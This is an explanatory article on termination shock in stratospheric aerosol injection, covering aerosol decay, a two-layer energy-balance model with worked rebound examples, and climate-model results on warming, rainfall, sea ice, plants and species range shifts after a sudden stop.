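# Termination shock in solar geoengineering: why stopping a technology does not undo it

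## Solar geoengineering and three meanings of "undoing" it

Solar geoengineering is a group of proposals for cooling the Earth by reflecting a small share of incoming sunlight back into space. The most studied proposal is stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI), in which aircraft would release reflective particles, or gases that form them, into the stratosphere. This layer of the atmosphere begins about 11 kilometres up at the poles and 17 at the equator. Nobody has yet done this on a scale that could change the climate.

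Much of the debate over whether to use solar geoengineering concerns what happens when a programme ends. The particles fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two and their cooling ends, but the greenhouse gases remain. If a large programme stopped suddenly, temperatures would therefore rise quickly, which climate scientists call termination shock.

### How SAI would cool the planet

The Earth's temperature depends on the balance between energy arriving from the sun and heat escaping to space. Radiative forcing is a change imposed on that balance, measured in watts per square metre of the planet's surface. Greenhouse gases hold back outgoing heat, so they have a positive forcing, which warms the planet. *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* (Parker and Irvine, 2018) uses a forcing of about 7.4 watts per square metre for a quadrupling of carbon dioxide. Reflective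 particles have a negative forcing, which cools the planet, because they send sunlight back to space before it reaches the ground.

As a global average, the forcings from greenhouse gases and from the particles roughly add up. If greenhouse gases exert +4 watts per square metre and the particles −1, the climate responds to about +3. If the particles are gone, it responds to +4 again.

Even reaching −1 would be a large undertaking. Parker and Irvine estimate that anything above that level would need fleets of hundreds of aircraft, probably flying from many airfields. For a very large programme, they assume about $50 billion for hardware at the start and $12.5 billion a year afterwards, in line with the highest estimates of the time. The yearly spending would have to continue because the aircraft must keep replacing the particles that fall out.

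Volcanic eruptions are the natural model for SAI. In June 1991 Mount Pinatubo, in the Philippines, injected about 20 million tons of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere. The gas turned into tiny droplets of sulphuric acid, winds carried them around the globe, and the average surface temperature fell by about 0.5 °C before recovering over the next two or three years. An eruption is an imperfect model because it delivers a single pulse, which ends when the oceans have barely begun to respond, whereas an SAI programme would replenish the aerosol layer for decades.

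Still, there is little doubt about SAI's basic cooling effect. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, a Carnegie Endowment collection on the geopolitics of geoengineering, treats past volcanic eruptions and a wide range of climate models as clear evidence that SAI could start to lower average temperatures within months. Its effects on particular regions are less certain. Cooling would be uneven, rainfall would also change, and in some places the models disagree about whether it would increase or decrease.

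SAI cannot remove the greenhouse gases that cause the warming. They stay in the air, and carbon dioxide continues to dissolve into the oceans and make them more acidic, regardless of how much sunlight SAI reflects. SAI masks part of the gases' effect on temperature. This masked warming is the difference between the actual temperature and the temperature that the same greenhouse gases would produce without SAI. If a programme holds the temperature level while emissions continue, the difference grows every year, and the aircraft have to supply more cooling.

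### Where SAI stands in late 2026

SAI exists mainly in laboratories and computer simulations. The German broadcaster DW counts two completed outdoor experiments with small aerosol releases since 2008, in Russia and the UK. Universities cancelled other trials in the UK and Sweden after opposition from local and campaign groups. A start-up called Make Sunsets says it has launched 213 balloons of sulphur dioxide, and it sells the supposed benefit as "cooling credits". The quantities are far too small to affect global temperature. Mexico responded to the launches by banning solar geoengineering above its territory.

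Funding for solar geoengineering is growing faster than experimentation. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Who funds and who pays* (2026) puts known spending at under $6 million in 2020 and over $60 million in 2025, and estimates that actual spending is probably at least three to four times higher. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is now one of the main funders. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* lists £57 million from ARIA for 26 projects between 2026 and 2029. Five experiments in ARIA's programme are planned outdoors, but at least one, an attempt to thicken Arctic sea ice with seawater, does not involve SAI.

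Private investors have put $75 million into the start-up Stardust, the biggest entry in a ranking of funders by SRM360, an information site on sunlight reflection. *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* (Young, 2026) reported that the company is developing its own reflective particles and wants governments as customers.

Opinion on solar geoengineering is sharply divided. In October 2026, more than 250 people met in Reykjavik for a three-day summit on deliberate intervention in the climate. Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) contrasted the summit with a call that hundreds of researchers had signed only a few years earlier for a Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, which would end public funding for research in the field.

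In the latest session, legislators in 29 US states introduced 70 bills against geoengineering or weather modification, and one became law, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research*, which argues against such bans. Tennessee, Louisiana and Florida have bans in force. Very little has been done internationally. The UN Environment Assembly has considered two resolutions on reflecting sunlight and adopted neither, according to Lazard.

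Some policymakers in the US and the European Union are nonetheless considering the technology in private, according to two former officials who spoke at a Washington workshop (Hiar, 2026, *Behind closed doors, the politics of solar geoengineering are shifting*). The extent of that interest is hard to judge from outside.

### What counts as a termination shock

Since no programme exists, termination shock is a prediction about a hypothetical event, and for years people used the phrase loosely. Parker and Irvine define it more precisely as "a rapid and substantial rise in global temperatures" after deployment ceases. They conclude that it would occur only if SAI were supplying a large amount of cooling, stopped suddenly, and then stayed off for a long time.

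There is no agreed threshold for a dangerous rate of warming, so Parker and Irvine base one on the standard scenarios of future emissions. The planet warms by at most about 0.2 °C per decade in an optimistic scenario with deep emissions cuts, and by about 0.5 °C per decade at the peak of a very high-emissions scenario. Parker and Irvine take an extra 0.2 °C per decade as the most that a stop should add. Roughly half of the eventual warming arrives in the first decade after an abrupt change in forcing, so losing 0.4 °C of cooling would add about 0.2 °C in that decade. A programme that cools the planet by less than 0.4 °C could therefore end overnight without a termination shock. This figure is rough because it depends on a judgment about what rate of warming is tolerable, and the extra warming would come on top of whatever greenhouse gases were already causing.

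Termination shock requires a large cooling effect, which rules out some cases that sound alarming. If a government abandoned SAI in its second year because voters blamed the programme for a flood, little warming would follow, because SAI would have masked very little by then.

Suddenness matters because phasing out a programme over decades also leads to warming, but slowly enough that people and ecosystems have a better chance of adapting. Duration matters because particles already in the stratosphere keep reflecting sunlight for months. Parker and Irvine conclude that temperatures would not have time to rise appreciably if flights resumed at their old level within a few months. SRM360's *What Is Termination Shock?* puts the limit at a year or two. On either estimate, an earthquake that closed an airbase for a season would not cause termination shock.

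### Halting, the prior state and the state without use

Supporters sometimes list reversibility among SAI's advantages. "Reversing" it can mean at least three things, and whether supporters are right depends on which one they mean.

One meaning is halting, or stopping use of the technology regardless of what follows. Halting SAI is physically easy because the aircraft stay on the ground and the particles come down by themselves.

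A second meaning is a return to the state of the world before the first flight. Most people probably have this in mind when they hear that a decision can be undone.

The remaining one is a return to the state without use, meaning the condition the world would be in now had nobody ever started.

The prior state and the state without use are easy to confuse because they are nearly the same for a brief intervention. Pinatubo's particles were gone within about three years. Greenhouse gases add only a few hundredths of a degree in that time, so when the cooling faded, the climate returned to roughly where it had been, which was also roughly where it would have been without the eruption. If a programme runs for decades, the two states differ more because greenhouse gases have longer to warm the climate.

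Suppose that SAI begins when the world is 2.0 °C warmer than in pre-industrial times, and holds it at that temperature. That starting point is not far off. Carbon Brief's *DeBriefed 4 December 2026* (2026) reported that global temperatures had just reached 2 °C for a whole month for the first time, although the long-term average is lower. Suppose also that, without SAI, greenhouse gases would add a steady 0.25 °C per decade. After forty years, the programme stops overnight and nobody restarts it.

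| Year | Actual temperature | Temperature without SAI | Masked warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (first flights) | 2.0 °C | 2.0 °C | none |
| 20 | 2.0 °C | 2.5 °C | 0.5 °C |
| 40 (sudden stop) | 2.0 °C | 3.0 °C | 1.0 °C |
| 50 | 2.75 to 3.25 °C | 3.25 °C | 0.5 °C to none |

The numbers are illustrative but not extreme. The UN Environment Programme expects warming to peak between 2.2 and 3.6 °C this century, according to *Solar Radiation Management*, a memo from the French foreign-policy institute Ifri. For year 50, the lower temperature assumes that half of the masked warming has returned after a decade, as in Parker and Irvine's rule of thumb. The higher temperature assumes that all of it has returned, which is the limit of the rebound over "about a decade" that SRM360 describes. Either way, the planet warms three to five times as fast as it would have without SAI.

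The top row shows the prior state, which is 2.0 °C with the greenhouse gases of year 0 and no injected particles. During the programme, the world stays at 2.0 °C only because the aircraft keep flying. Grounding them moves the temperature away from 2.0 °C and towards the values in the column headed "Temperature without SAI", because stopping SAI does not remove the forty years of greenhouse gases emitted during the programme.

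The two states could be made to coincide in one way. If people stopped emitting and then removed enough carbon dioxide to bring greenhouse gases back to their year-0 level, the temperature without SAI would in time fall back to about 2.0 °C. No masked warming would remain, and SAI flights could stop without consequence. But the carbon removal, not the end of SAI, would have restored the prior climate.

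Even after stopping SAI, the world would never quite reach the state without use. The temperature would converge on the path without SAI, but people and ecosystems would have a different history. Without SAI, farmers, cities and wildlife would have had forty years to adjust to the extra degree. After a sudden stop, they would face most of it within a decade or so. Land would also warm faster than the oceans during the rebound, which, as SRM360 notes, would disturb regional rainfall for a time. Some differences might be beneficial, since four cooler decades could spare ice that would otherwise have melted.

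The distinction matters for artificial intelligence because an operator may still be able to switch off a system long after the staff, skills and procedures that once did its work have gone. An assurance that the system can be shut down covers only halting it, not how the people who depend on it would fare afterwards.

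## Why the warming returns quickly

If a large SAI programme stopped for good, the temperature would barely change for several months, then rise steeply for about a decade and slowly for centuries after that. The warming follows this pattern because the particles, the planet's surface and the deep ocean respond at different speeds.

### How fast the particles fall out

The more particles there are in the stratosphere, the more of them fall out each day. The layer therefore loses a constant fraction of what is left in each period, rather than a constant amount. If F0 is the particles' forcing on the day injections stop, their forcing t years later is

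F(t) = F0 · exp(−t/τ)

Here τ (tau) is the time the layer takes to shrink to about 37% of its original size. Parker and Irvine estimate it at roughly one year, based on measurements after large volcanic eruptions. At that rate, 98% of the particles remain after a week, 92% after a month, half after a little over eight months, and about 5% after three years. Keeping the layer constant therefore requires adding as much material each year as the whole layer contains.

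One year is a rounded average. *A Climate Intervention Dynamical Emulator (CIDER) for scenario space exploration* (Farley, MacMartin and colleagues, 2026) describes a fast approximation of two full climate models. It uses the same exponential form but fits a separate decay rate for each latitude of injection. It also adds a term for the size of the programme, because extra material has less effect when the layer is already thick. Droplets in a thick layer collide and merge into larger ones, which scatter sunlight less efficiently. These refinements don't change the order of magnitude, which is still about a year.

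Carbon dioxide lasts far longer than the aerosols. *Impact of idealized future stratospheric aerosol injection*, by Tjiputra, Grini and Lee, reports that even if emissions stopped today, carbon dioxide's long life in the air and the ocean's slow response would keep the planet warming for decades, and some of the changes would last for many centuries. The greenhouse forcing would therefore barely change during a rebound. With +4 watts per square metre from greenhouse gases and −2 from SAI, the total would rise from +2 to about +3.3 a year after the last flight, and to +3.9 after three years.

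### A model with two layers

The forcing returns within about three years, but the temperature takes longer because water needs a great deal of heat to warm up. Climate scientists often describe this delay with a two-layer energy-balance model. The upper layer stands for the air, the land surface and the top of the ocean, and the lower layer for the deep ocean. Two equations govern them:

C · dT/dt = F − λT − γ(T − Td)

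Cd · dTd/dt = γ(T − Td)

T and Td are the changes in surface and deep-ocean temperature from a climate in balance. The left side of the first equation is the heat that builds up in the upper layer each year. On the right, F is the forcing, and λT is the extra heat that a warmer surface loses to space, which eventually stops the warming. The term γ(T − Td) is the heat that flows into the deep ocean, and it is larger the further the deep ocean lags behind the surface. The second equation adds that heat to the deep ocean.

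Geoffroy, Saint-Martin and colleagues (2012), in *Transient climate response in a two-box energy-balance model. Part I*, fitted these equations to 12 full climate models. They took runs in which the modellers quadrupled carbon dioxide overnight, read the parameters off the resulting warming, and then tried the fitted equations on different runs in which carbon dioxide rose by 1% a year. The simple model reproduced the gradual warming well, though it ran slightly too warm for a few of the 12. The journal version, *Transient Climate Response in a Two-Layer Energy-Balance Model. Part I* (2013), has slightly different averages, which *Building Interpretable Climate Emulators for Economics* (2024) reproduces:

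| Parameter | Meaning | Average |
|---|---|---|
| C | Heat capacity of the upper layer | 7.3 watt-years per m² per °C |
| Cd | Heat capacity of the deep ocean | 106 watt-years per m² per °C |
| λ | Extra heat lost to space | 1.13 watts per m² per °C |
| γ | Heat exchange between the layers | 0.73 watts per m² per °C |

If no heat escaped, a surplus of one watt per square metre would take 7.3 years to warm the upper layer by 1 °C and 106 years to warm the deep ocean by the same amount. The 2012 draft, which has nearly the same averages, gives the two heat capacities as equivalent depths of water, about 80 metres for the upper layer and 1,100 metres for the deep ocean.

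With these values, any sudden change in forcing produces a response in two parts, with time constants of about 4 and 240 years. *The physics of climate change* (2018) uses rounder numbers and gives 6 and 600 years. The large difference in the slow part matters little here, because most of the rebound comes from the fast part.

### A worked example

Suppose an SAI programme grows steadily for 50 years until it masks 1 °C of warming, then stops overnight. Because the equations are linear, the effects of SAI and greenhouse gases can be calculated separately and added together. While it grows, the programme adds an average of 0.2 °C of cooling per decade, which would roughly cancel greenhouse warming at the same rate and keep the planet's temperature about level.

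To mask 1 °C of warming by year 50, the particles must exert a forcing of −1.92 watts per square metre. If that forcing continued indefinitely, it would eventually cool the surface by 1.92/1.13, or 1.70 °C. At year 50 the surface is only 1 °C cooler than it would be without SAI because the deep ocean has cooled very little so far, by just 0.14 °C on the same comparison.

After the stop, the forcing decays with τ = 1 year. Solving the two equations gives the masked warming M that is left after t years:

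M(t) = 1.28 · exp(−t/3.88) + 0.07 · exp(−t/242) − 0.35 · exp(−t)

The first term is the fast response of the surface, and the second is the slow response of the deep ocean. The third accounts for the particles still falling out of the air. On the day geoengineering stops, the three terms add up to 1 °C.

| Years after the stop | Particles left | Masked warming left | Warming caused by the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
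| 1 | 37% | 0.93 °C | 0.07 °C |
| 2 | 14% | 0.79 °C | 0.21 °C |
| 5 | under 1% | 0.42 °C | 0.58 °C |
| 10 | none to speak of | 0.16 °C | 0.84 °C |
| 50 | none | 0.06 °C | 0.94 °C |

Parker and Irvine's benchmark for a tolerable stop was an extra 0.2 °C of warming per decade. In this example, the stop adds that much in about two years and about 0.8 °C in ten. The warming is fastest in the second and third years, at about 0.14 °C a year, or seven times the benchmark rate. Greenhouse gases continue to add about 0.2 °C per decade, so the planet warms by about 1 °C in total in the ten years after the last flight.

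The surface warms quickly after the stop because it is losing less heat than it would have without the particles. A surface that is 1 °C cooler than it would otherwise be radiates 1.13 watts per square metre less to space and passes 0.63 watts less to the deep ocean, which has stayed relatively warm. While the particles are in place, their −1.92 watts outweigh both effects. If they vanished at once, the surface would gain the combined 1.76 watts per square metre, enough to warm the upper layer by 0.24 °C in a year. In practice the particles leave gradually, which keeps the peak warming rate well below that. The slow response of the deep ocean therefore speeds up the early rebound of a briefly cooled surface.

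The ten-year result is fairly robust. Raising or lowering λ by one standard deviation across climate models gives values between 0.78 and 0.87 °C. *Recent global temperature surge amplified by record-low planetary albedo* (2024) excludes one Russian model because its deep-ocean heat capacity is unusually large. Using the paper's averages without that model, which lowers the deep-ocean heat capacity from 106 to 91, gives 0.83 °C.

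The one-year result is less certain and probably too low, because the two-layer model lumps the land together with 80 metres of seawater, although land warms much faster. In *Projections of the pace of warming following an abrupt increase*, Caldeira and Myhrvold (2013) fitted several kinds of curve to 20 climate models, and curves with three time constants rather than two matched every model best. The shortest time constant was typically around eight months and covered about a quarter of the eventual warming, which they suspect reflects the rapid heating of land. They also warn that a good fit with two time constants doesn't prove that the climate has two separate layers. They get respectable results by treating the ocean as a single column through which heat diffuses, an approach that Farley and colleagues also use.

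A brief interruption is a useful check on the simple model. SRM360 cites a study in which a one-year break in a large programme reduced its cooling by 20%. In the example above, a one-year break reduces the cooling by at most about 16%. The cooling is weakest roughly a year and a half after flights resume at their old rate, because the layer takes time to rebuild and the surface takes time to respond.

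### Why cloud brightening fades sooner

Marine cloud brightening, another proposal, would use ships to spray sea salt into low clouds to make them more reflective. The salt stays in the lower atmosphere and rains out or falls to the surface within days. Parker and Irvine expect the same of the particles used in cirrus thinning, which would reduce the high, thin clouds that trap heat. In both cases the forcing would be gone within about a week or two of the last operation.

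The temperature would still take weeks or longer to rise noticeably, because the land and the upper ocean have to warm in either case. In the two-layer model, if a cloud-brightening programme that had masked the same 1 °C stopped, 0.21 °C of that warming would return in the first year, compared with 0.07 °C for SAI. After ten years, 0.86 °C would have returned for cloud brightening and 0.84 °C for SAI. The long life of stratospheric particles slows the warming at first, which matters a good deal to anyone trying to repair a broken system, but it has almost no effect on the temperature a decade later.

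### Half of what?

The sources appear to disagree about how much warming comes back within ten years. Parker and Irvine use one half. SRM360 describes a rebound largely over in about a decade, and the worked example gives 84%. Reflective's *Physical Impacts of Deployment Interruption*, an entry in a catalogue of scientific uncertainties about SAI, cites the one-half rule but also gives an example of faster warming, in which a programme that has cooled the planet by 0.5 °C over ten years loses 0.2 °C, or 40%, of that cooling within two years of stopping.

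The one-half rule comes from Caldeira and Myhrvold. In their 20 models, carbon dioxide quadrupled instantly and then stayed constant. After ten years, the median model had reached 54% (range 38 to 61%) of its equilibrium warming, which is the temperature change once the deep ocean has fully adjusted, many centuries later. After a century, it had reached 71%.

A gradual SAI programme never gets near its equilibrium response. In the worked example, the programme achieved 1 °C of cooling, while the equilibrium cooling was 1.70 °C. The 0.84 °C of warming that returns in ten years is 84% of the achieved cooling and 49% of the equilibrium cooling. The 84% would matter more to people living through the rebound, because it is the share of the cooling they had experienced that they would lose.

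The warming would return more slowly after a much longer programme. If SAI had masked 1 °C for a thousand years or more, until the deep ocean was also 1 °C cooler, the same equations give only 0.55 °C of warming in the first decade after it stopped. The cold deep water would keep absorbing heat from the surface and delay the rest of the warming for centuries. Reflective notes that the fraction of warming that returns quickly depends on how long the programme has run and how strong it was. For the decades-long programmes that people discuss, most of the cooling disappears within ten years of stopping.

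This means two earlier figures need adjusting. Parker and Irvine's threshold of 0.4 °C, below which a programme could end overnight without a termination shock, applies the one-half rule to the cooling itself. After a 50-year build-up, stopping a programme that had achieved only about 0.24 °C of cooling would bring back 0.2 °C in a decade. Their looser wording, "a few tenths of a degree", covers both values. In the illustration where SAI held the world at 2.0 °C for forty years, the two-layer model gives about 3.1 °C for year 50, close to the upper end of the earlier range of 2.75 to 3.25 °C.

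### Where the rebound ends up

The temperature heads for the state without use, but there are two reasons why it might not land exactly there.

The deep ocean is one of them. It absorbed less heat during the programme than it otherwise would have, and it makes up the difference slowly. In the example, this leaves the surface a negligible 0.06 °C cooler after 50 years, but the effect grows with the size of the programme. Tjiputra and colleagues simulated an extreme case in which injections grew for 80 years to counter very high emissions. After the injections stopped, the temperature settled about 0.5 °C below the run without SAI. With a similar forcing, which builds up over 80 years to about −8 watts per square metre, the two-layer model leaves a gap of about 0.4 °C after the fast part of the rebound. The ocean's lag could therefore account for most of the gap they found.

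The ocean's slow response also affects programmes that start late. Brody, Visioni and colleagues (2024), in *Kicking the can down the road*, compared programmes that began in 2035 and 2045 and aimed for the same temperature. The later programme still needed about 20% more sulphur dioxide after surface temperatures had converged, because the planet had stored extra heat below the surface during the delay.

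The other reason is carbon. Dead plant matter in the soil decays more slowly in a cooler climate, so more carbon stays in the ground, and the ocean takes up more as well. SAI would thus lower the amount of carbon dioxide in the air somewhat, even though it removes none directly. How much is uncertain:

- Tjiputra and colleagues found about 15 parts per million less carbon dioxide by 2100. They put the weak response of the land down to a shortage of nitrogen, which limits how much extra carbon plants can use.
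- Jiang, Zhang and Cao (2018), in *Simulated effect of sunshade solar geoengineering on the global carbon cycle*, found 110 parts per million less by the same year, a cut of 12%, most of it thanks to land.
- Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2024) used a scenario with moderate emissions and expressed the effect as an allowance. With SAI, people could emit 25 to 53 billion tonnes more carbon by 2069, or 3 to 6%, for the same concentration in the air.

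At the concentrations of a high-emissions world, 15 parts per million makes a difference of less than 0.1 °C. A 12% cut reduces the forcing by about 0.6 watts per square metre, which would lower the temperature by about 0.3 °C within a few decades and nearly 0.6 °C in the long run. If Jiang and colleagues are right, the carbon effect would be a substantial side benefit while it lasted.

The extra carbon that land and ocean store under SAI might not stay there after a stop. Zhao and colleagues found that an abrupt stop weakens carbon uptake by both land and ocean and makes permafrost, the frozen ground of the far north, shrink rapidly. *Counter-Geoengineering* (2024) warns that a stop would trigger further warming as the stored carbon escapes. That is true compared with the temperature on the day of the stop. But much of this carbon would already have been in the air if nobody had used SAI,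 so its release mainly brings the temperature closer to what it would have been without SAI. To push the temperature above that level, land and ocean would have to release more carbon than they had saved, and in the simulation by Tjiputra and colleagues they released less. Plants returned to the carbon levels of the run without SAI, while the soil kept some of its extra carbon through the following century.

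Taking up carbon also harms the ocean. In the same simulation, the ocean absorbed nearly 10% more carbon with SAI than without it. Changes in circulation carried acidification into the deep North Atlantic faster and over a wider area than if SAI had never begun.

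## What climate models show after a sudden stop

The two-layer model gives the planet's whole surface a single temperature, so it can't show where warming would be fastest after a stop, or what would happen to rain, ice and crops. Climate scientists study those questions with full climate models, which divide the air, land and ocean into many thousands of cells and calculate how heat, water and wind move between them.

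The first simulations of a sudden stop date from 2006 and 2007. Matthews and Caldeira (2008), in *Transient climate-carbon simulations of planetary geoengineering*, summarised a simulation they had published the year before, in which dimmer sunlight offset the warming from continuing emissions. Caldeira told Scientific American that, as far as he knew, nobody had previously simulated a geoengineering scheme year by year over a century. He compared the rapid warming after a failure to withdrawal from an addiction.

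*The impact of abrupt suspension of solar radiation management (termination effect)* (Jones, Haywood and colleagues, 2013) lists five studies of a sudden stop up to 2012. In all of them, the global temperature responded within about five years. But each group had used its own model, emissions, amount of cooling and stop date, so when two results differed, it was hard to tell whether the models or the scenarios were responsible.

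### Eleven models, one set of instructions

The Geoengineering Model Intercomparison Project (GeoMIP) deals with this problem by having many groups run the same experiment. Its sudden-stop experiment is called G2, and Jones and colleagues compared the results from 11 models.

In G2, carbon dioxide rises by 1% a year from its pre-industrial level, and the modellers offset it by dimming the sun a little more each year. They could use equal steps because greenhouse forcing grows with the logarithm of the concentration, so a steady percentage rise adds about the same forcing every year. Each group already knew how much dimming would cancel a quadrupling of carbon dioxide, which takes about 140 years at 1% a year, so the annual step was roughly 1/140 of that dimming. After 50 years, the modellers restored the sun to full strength in a single step and ran the models for another 20 years.

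Just before the stop, the average temperature across the models was 0.12 °C above the pre-industrial level. With the same carbon dioxide and no dimming, it was 1.33 °C above that level. The dimming was therefore masking about 1.2 °C of warming.

All 11 models then warmed rapidly towards the temperature they would have had without dimming. The gap shrank to 37% of its original size in 6.3 years on average, with a standard deviation of two years. At that rate, about 80% of the masked warming returns in a decade, close to the 84% the two-layer model gives for a 50-year SAI programme. Most models had not quite closed the gap when the experiment ended. In the last decade they were about 0.2 °C cooler on average than without dimming, which Jones and colleagues attribute to the heat the ocean had not absorbed during the dimming.

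To compare the models, they calculated how much faster the climate changed in the ten years after the stop than it did, on average, over 70 years of rising carbon dioxide without any dimming:

| Quantity | Average speed-up | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Global temperature (11 models) | 4.1 times | 2.4 to 7.0 |
| Global rain and snow (11 models) | 6.9 times | 4.0 to 15.1 |
| Loss of Arctic sea ice (5 models) | 4.3 times | 2.9 to 6.9 |
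| Loss of Antarctic sea ice (5 models) | 2.8 times | −0.7 to 4.9 |
| Plant growth on land (10 models) | 0.9 times | 0.2 to 1.8 |

The temperature figure corresponds to warming of roughly 1.2 °C per decade. Antarctic ice barely changed in the one model with a negative number, so the negative sign does not indicate a meaningful change in the opposite direction, as it normally would. Jones and colleagues warn that these ratios depend on the scenario and the date of the stop, so they are useful for comparing models within G2 but not as forecasts.

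A weakness of G2 is that it restores full sunlight instantly, while real particles take a year or two to fall out of the atmosphere. One of the 11 models had also run a GeoMIP experiment called G4, which uses aerosols instead of a dimmer sun. In that model, the gap took 8.3 years to shrink to 37% of its initial size with aerosols and 6.4 years with dimming. The difference is modest because the ocean causes most of the delay in both cases.

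### Warmth, ice and rain

The models agree most on the geographic pattern of warming. Land warms faster than the ocean, the Northern Hemisphere faster than the Southern, and the Arctic fastest. In G2, the Arctic warms by about 2.4 °C per decade after the stop, compared with 0.7 °C per decade when carbon dioxide rises without dimming and up to about 0.4 °C per decade in late twentieth-century observations.

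After a sudden stop, the Arctic warms most, but the rate of warming increases most in the tropics and over the oceans. These regions warm slowly under ordinary climate change, and after the stop the tropics warm three to five times as fast. People and wildlife in much of the tropics would therefore face a sharper change from what they were used to than those in the Arctic.

Sea ice follows the temperature. Jones and colleagues had ice data from only five models. In all five, the dimming held Arctic ice roughly steady for 50 years, and the ice shrank quickly after the dimming stopped. In the Antarctic, four of the five models show a faster decline after the stop. The models differ more on where the ice declines, particularly near its edge.

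Global rainfall also jumps. During the dimming, ten of the 11 models produced less rain than in pre-industrial times, even though temperatures were close to those of that period. Weaker sunlight evaporates less water, and extra carbon dioxide itself somewhat suppresses rainfall, so dimming enough to cancel the warming reduces rainfall too much. When full sunlight returns, rainfall speeds up more than warming does because it recovers from this deficit and then keeps rising with the temperature.

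Many places can still become drier after the stop, even though the planet becomes wetter on average. In most G2 models, rainfall increases in the middle and high latitudes and decreases around the Mediterranean, the Caribbean and northern South America. Over much of the rest of the world, the models differ on whether rainfall would rise or fall.

*Rapid and extensive warming following cessation of solar radiation management* (McCusker, 2014) looked more closely at what a sudden stop could mean for farming. The study used one full climate model and a very high-emissions scenario. SAI began in 2035, when the planet was about 2 °C warmer than in pre-industrial times, and within three years it supplied enough particles to return the temperature to roughly its late-twentieth-century level. The amount of sulphur then grew every year to offset new emissions, until it dropped to zero in 2060.

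Over the next 20 years the planet warmed by 1.16 °C per decade, about six times the observed rate since 1975. It warmed by nearly 4 °C in 30 years, compared with less than 2 °C over the same period without SAI. In the first five years, summers on land warmed at a rate of 3.3 °C per decade, and at about 8 °C per decade over much of the far north. The pace fell quickly after the first few years, so these rates do not mean that far northern summers became 8 °C hotter.

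Comparing the warming with natural variability gives a better sense of how unusual it would be. Land temperatures vary so much from year to year that five-year trends can be steep even in a stable climate. On average, the five-year summer trend after the stop was only 1.3 standard deviations of the trends that the same model produced for the twentieth century, so people might mistake it for a run of hot summers. The 20-year trend was 4.5 standard deviations, and more than six in many places where food is already scarce, including parts of the tropics where temperatures usually vary little. Unlike natural swings, the rebound continues in the same direction for two decades almost everywhere.

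Over those 20 years, 46% of the land both warmed and dried. McCusker advises caution about which areas these would be. India and the north-east of South America dried sharply in the first five years, but over 20 years the Indian monsoon strengthened and Brazil became wetter. Since the direction of change can depend on the period even within one model, a farmer or minister could learn little from its rainfall map. The finding that a large share of the land would get hotter and drier at the same time is more dependable.

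### Disagreement over plants

Results for plant growth varied the most among the G2 models. Plants use carbon dioxide to grow, and its steady rise is the main influence on growth in all ten models that simulate plants, with or without dimming. Stopping the dimming made no statistically significant difference to the global growth trend in five of these models, while growth slowed in four and sped up in one.

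Part of the disagreement comes from nitrogen, a nutrient that limits how much plants can use the extra carbon dioxide. Only three of the models include it. In a warmer climate, soil microbes break down dead matter faster and release more nitrogen, which fertilises the plants. On the simple ten-year measure, plants grow faster after the stop in all three of these models and slower in the other seven. Jones and colleagues are cautious about this result because the increase is significant in only one of the three.

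The global totals also combine regional gains and losses. In most models, plants north of about 30°N grow faster as the climate warms. Growth tends to fall in northern South America and around the Mediterranean, probably because these regions become hotter and drier, and many plants there are already short of water or near their heat limits.

These results do not forecast harvests, because plant growth in a climate model includes forests and grassland as well as fields, and a crop can fail because of one hot week at flowering even in a year when total growth is high. McCusker's argument about food is simpler and concerns trade. Countries have often survived bad harvests by buying from places with good ones. In the twentieth-century simulations, roughly half of the land was warming and half cooling at any given time, whereas nearly all of it warms at once after a stop. If heat reduces yields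 in most farming regions together, there may be no country with a surplus to sell.

### Why speed does harm of its own

A sudden stop leaves wildlife about a decade to adjust to warming that would otherwise have taken several decades. Ecosystems can struggle even when warming is a few tenths of a degree per decade.

As the climate warms, many species survive by moving to places that now have the temperature their old home used to have. Ecologists measure the pace they would need with a quantity called climate velocity:

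velocity (km per year) = warming (°C per year) ÷ temperature gradient (°C per km)

The gradient is the change in temperature with distance. If it gets 1 °C cooler for every 100 km towards the pole, warming of 0.02 °C a year moves the climate 2 km a year, and warming of 0.1 °C a year moves it 10 km. A mountain animal can keep pace by climbing a short distance. In the Amazon Basin, which is flat and has similar temperatures for hundreds of kilometres, an animal would have to travel very far to keep pace with the same warming.

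After a sudden stop, species would have to shift their ranges almost three times as fast as under climate change without geoengineering, according to *Geoengineering and Biodiversity*, a commentary by one of the researchers who made the calculation. The researchers used four climate models and the G4 experiment, in which SAI adds 5 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year from 2020 to 2070 under moderate emissions and then stops.

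In the decade after the stop, the median climate velocity was 10.4 km a year on land and 12.8 km a year in the ocean. That is more than four times the velocity under recent warming on land, and more than six times in the ocean. Studies have found that birds, mammals, fish, reptiles and insects have been shifting their ranges by an average of about 1.7 km a year. In the areas richest in mammal species, the temperature would move faster than 93% of the mammals in a broad sample typically spread. Amphibians, which travel less well, would probably do worse.

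Moving is even harder for species that need a particular combination of temperature and rainfall. On 29% of land, the two would shift in directions more than 90 degrees apart, each at least twice as fast as without SAI, so a plant species that followed the temperature would move away from the rainfall it needs. Temperate grasslands and forests are among the most exposed regions.

Climate velocity measures how quickly conditions change, not how many species die out. Some species could stay where they are because they tolerate more heat than they currently experience. Staying is harder in the tropics, where velocities are highest and many species already live close to their heat limits. Ten-year velocities also vary widely for natural reasons. Under the same emissions without SAI, about one ten-year period in ten had a land velocity above the typical value for the decade after the stop. Natural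 swings such as El Niño contribute to those high velocities and later reverse, while the warming after a stop persists.

In *Environmental consequences of interacting effects of changes in stratospheric ozone, ultraviolet radiation*, a panel convened by the UN Environment Programme likewise warned that organisms might not adapt to an abrupt start or stop, and stressed how little anyone knows about SAI's effects on ecosystems. The commentary on biodiversity doesn't rule out all solar geoengineering, since cooling could help some ecosystems threatened by heat, such as coral reefs, for as long as it lasted.

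### The same temperature with a different ocean

Global surface temperature is convenient for tracking a rebound, but two climates with the same surface temperature can differ greatly below the surface. Simulations in which geoengineering starts abruptly, rather than stops, show this most clearly.

*No Emergency Brake* (Pflüger, Wieners and colleagues, 2023) tested whether SAI started late in the century could restore an earlier climate. It compared two programmes in one climate model with very high emissions. One began in 2020 and held the planet at 1.5 °C above pre-industrial levels. The other began in 2080 and rapidly cooled the planet to the same temperature. By the 2090s, the two simulations had similar average surface temperatures.

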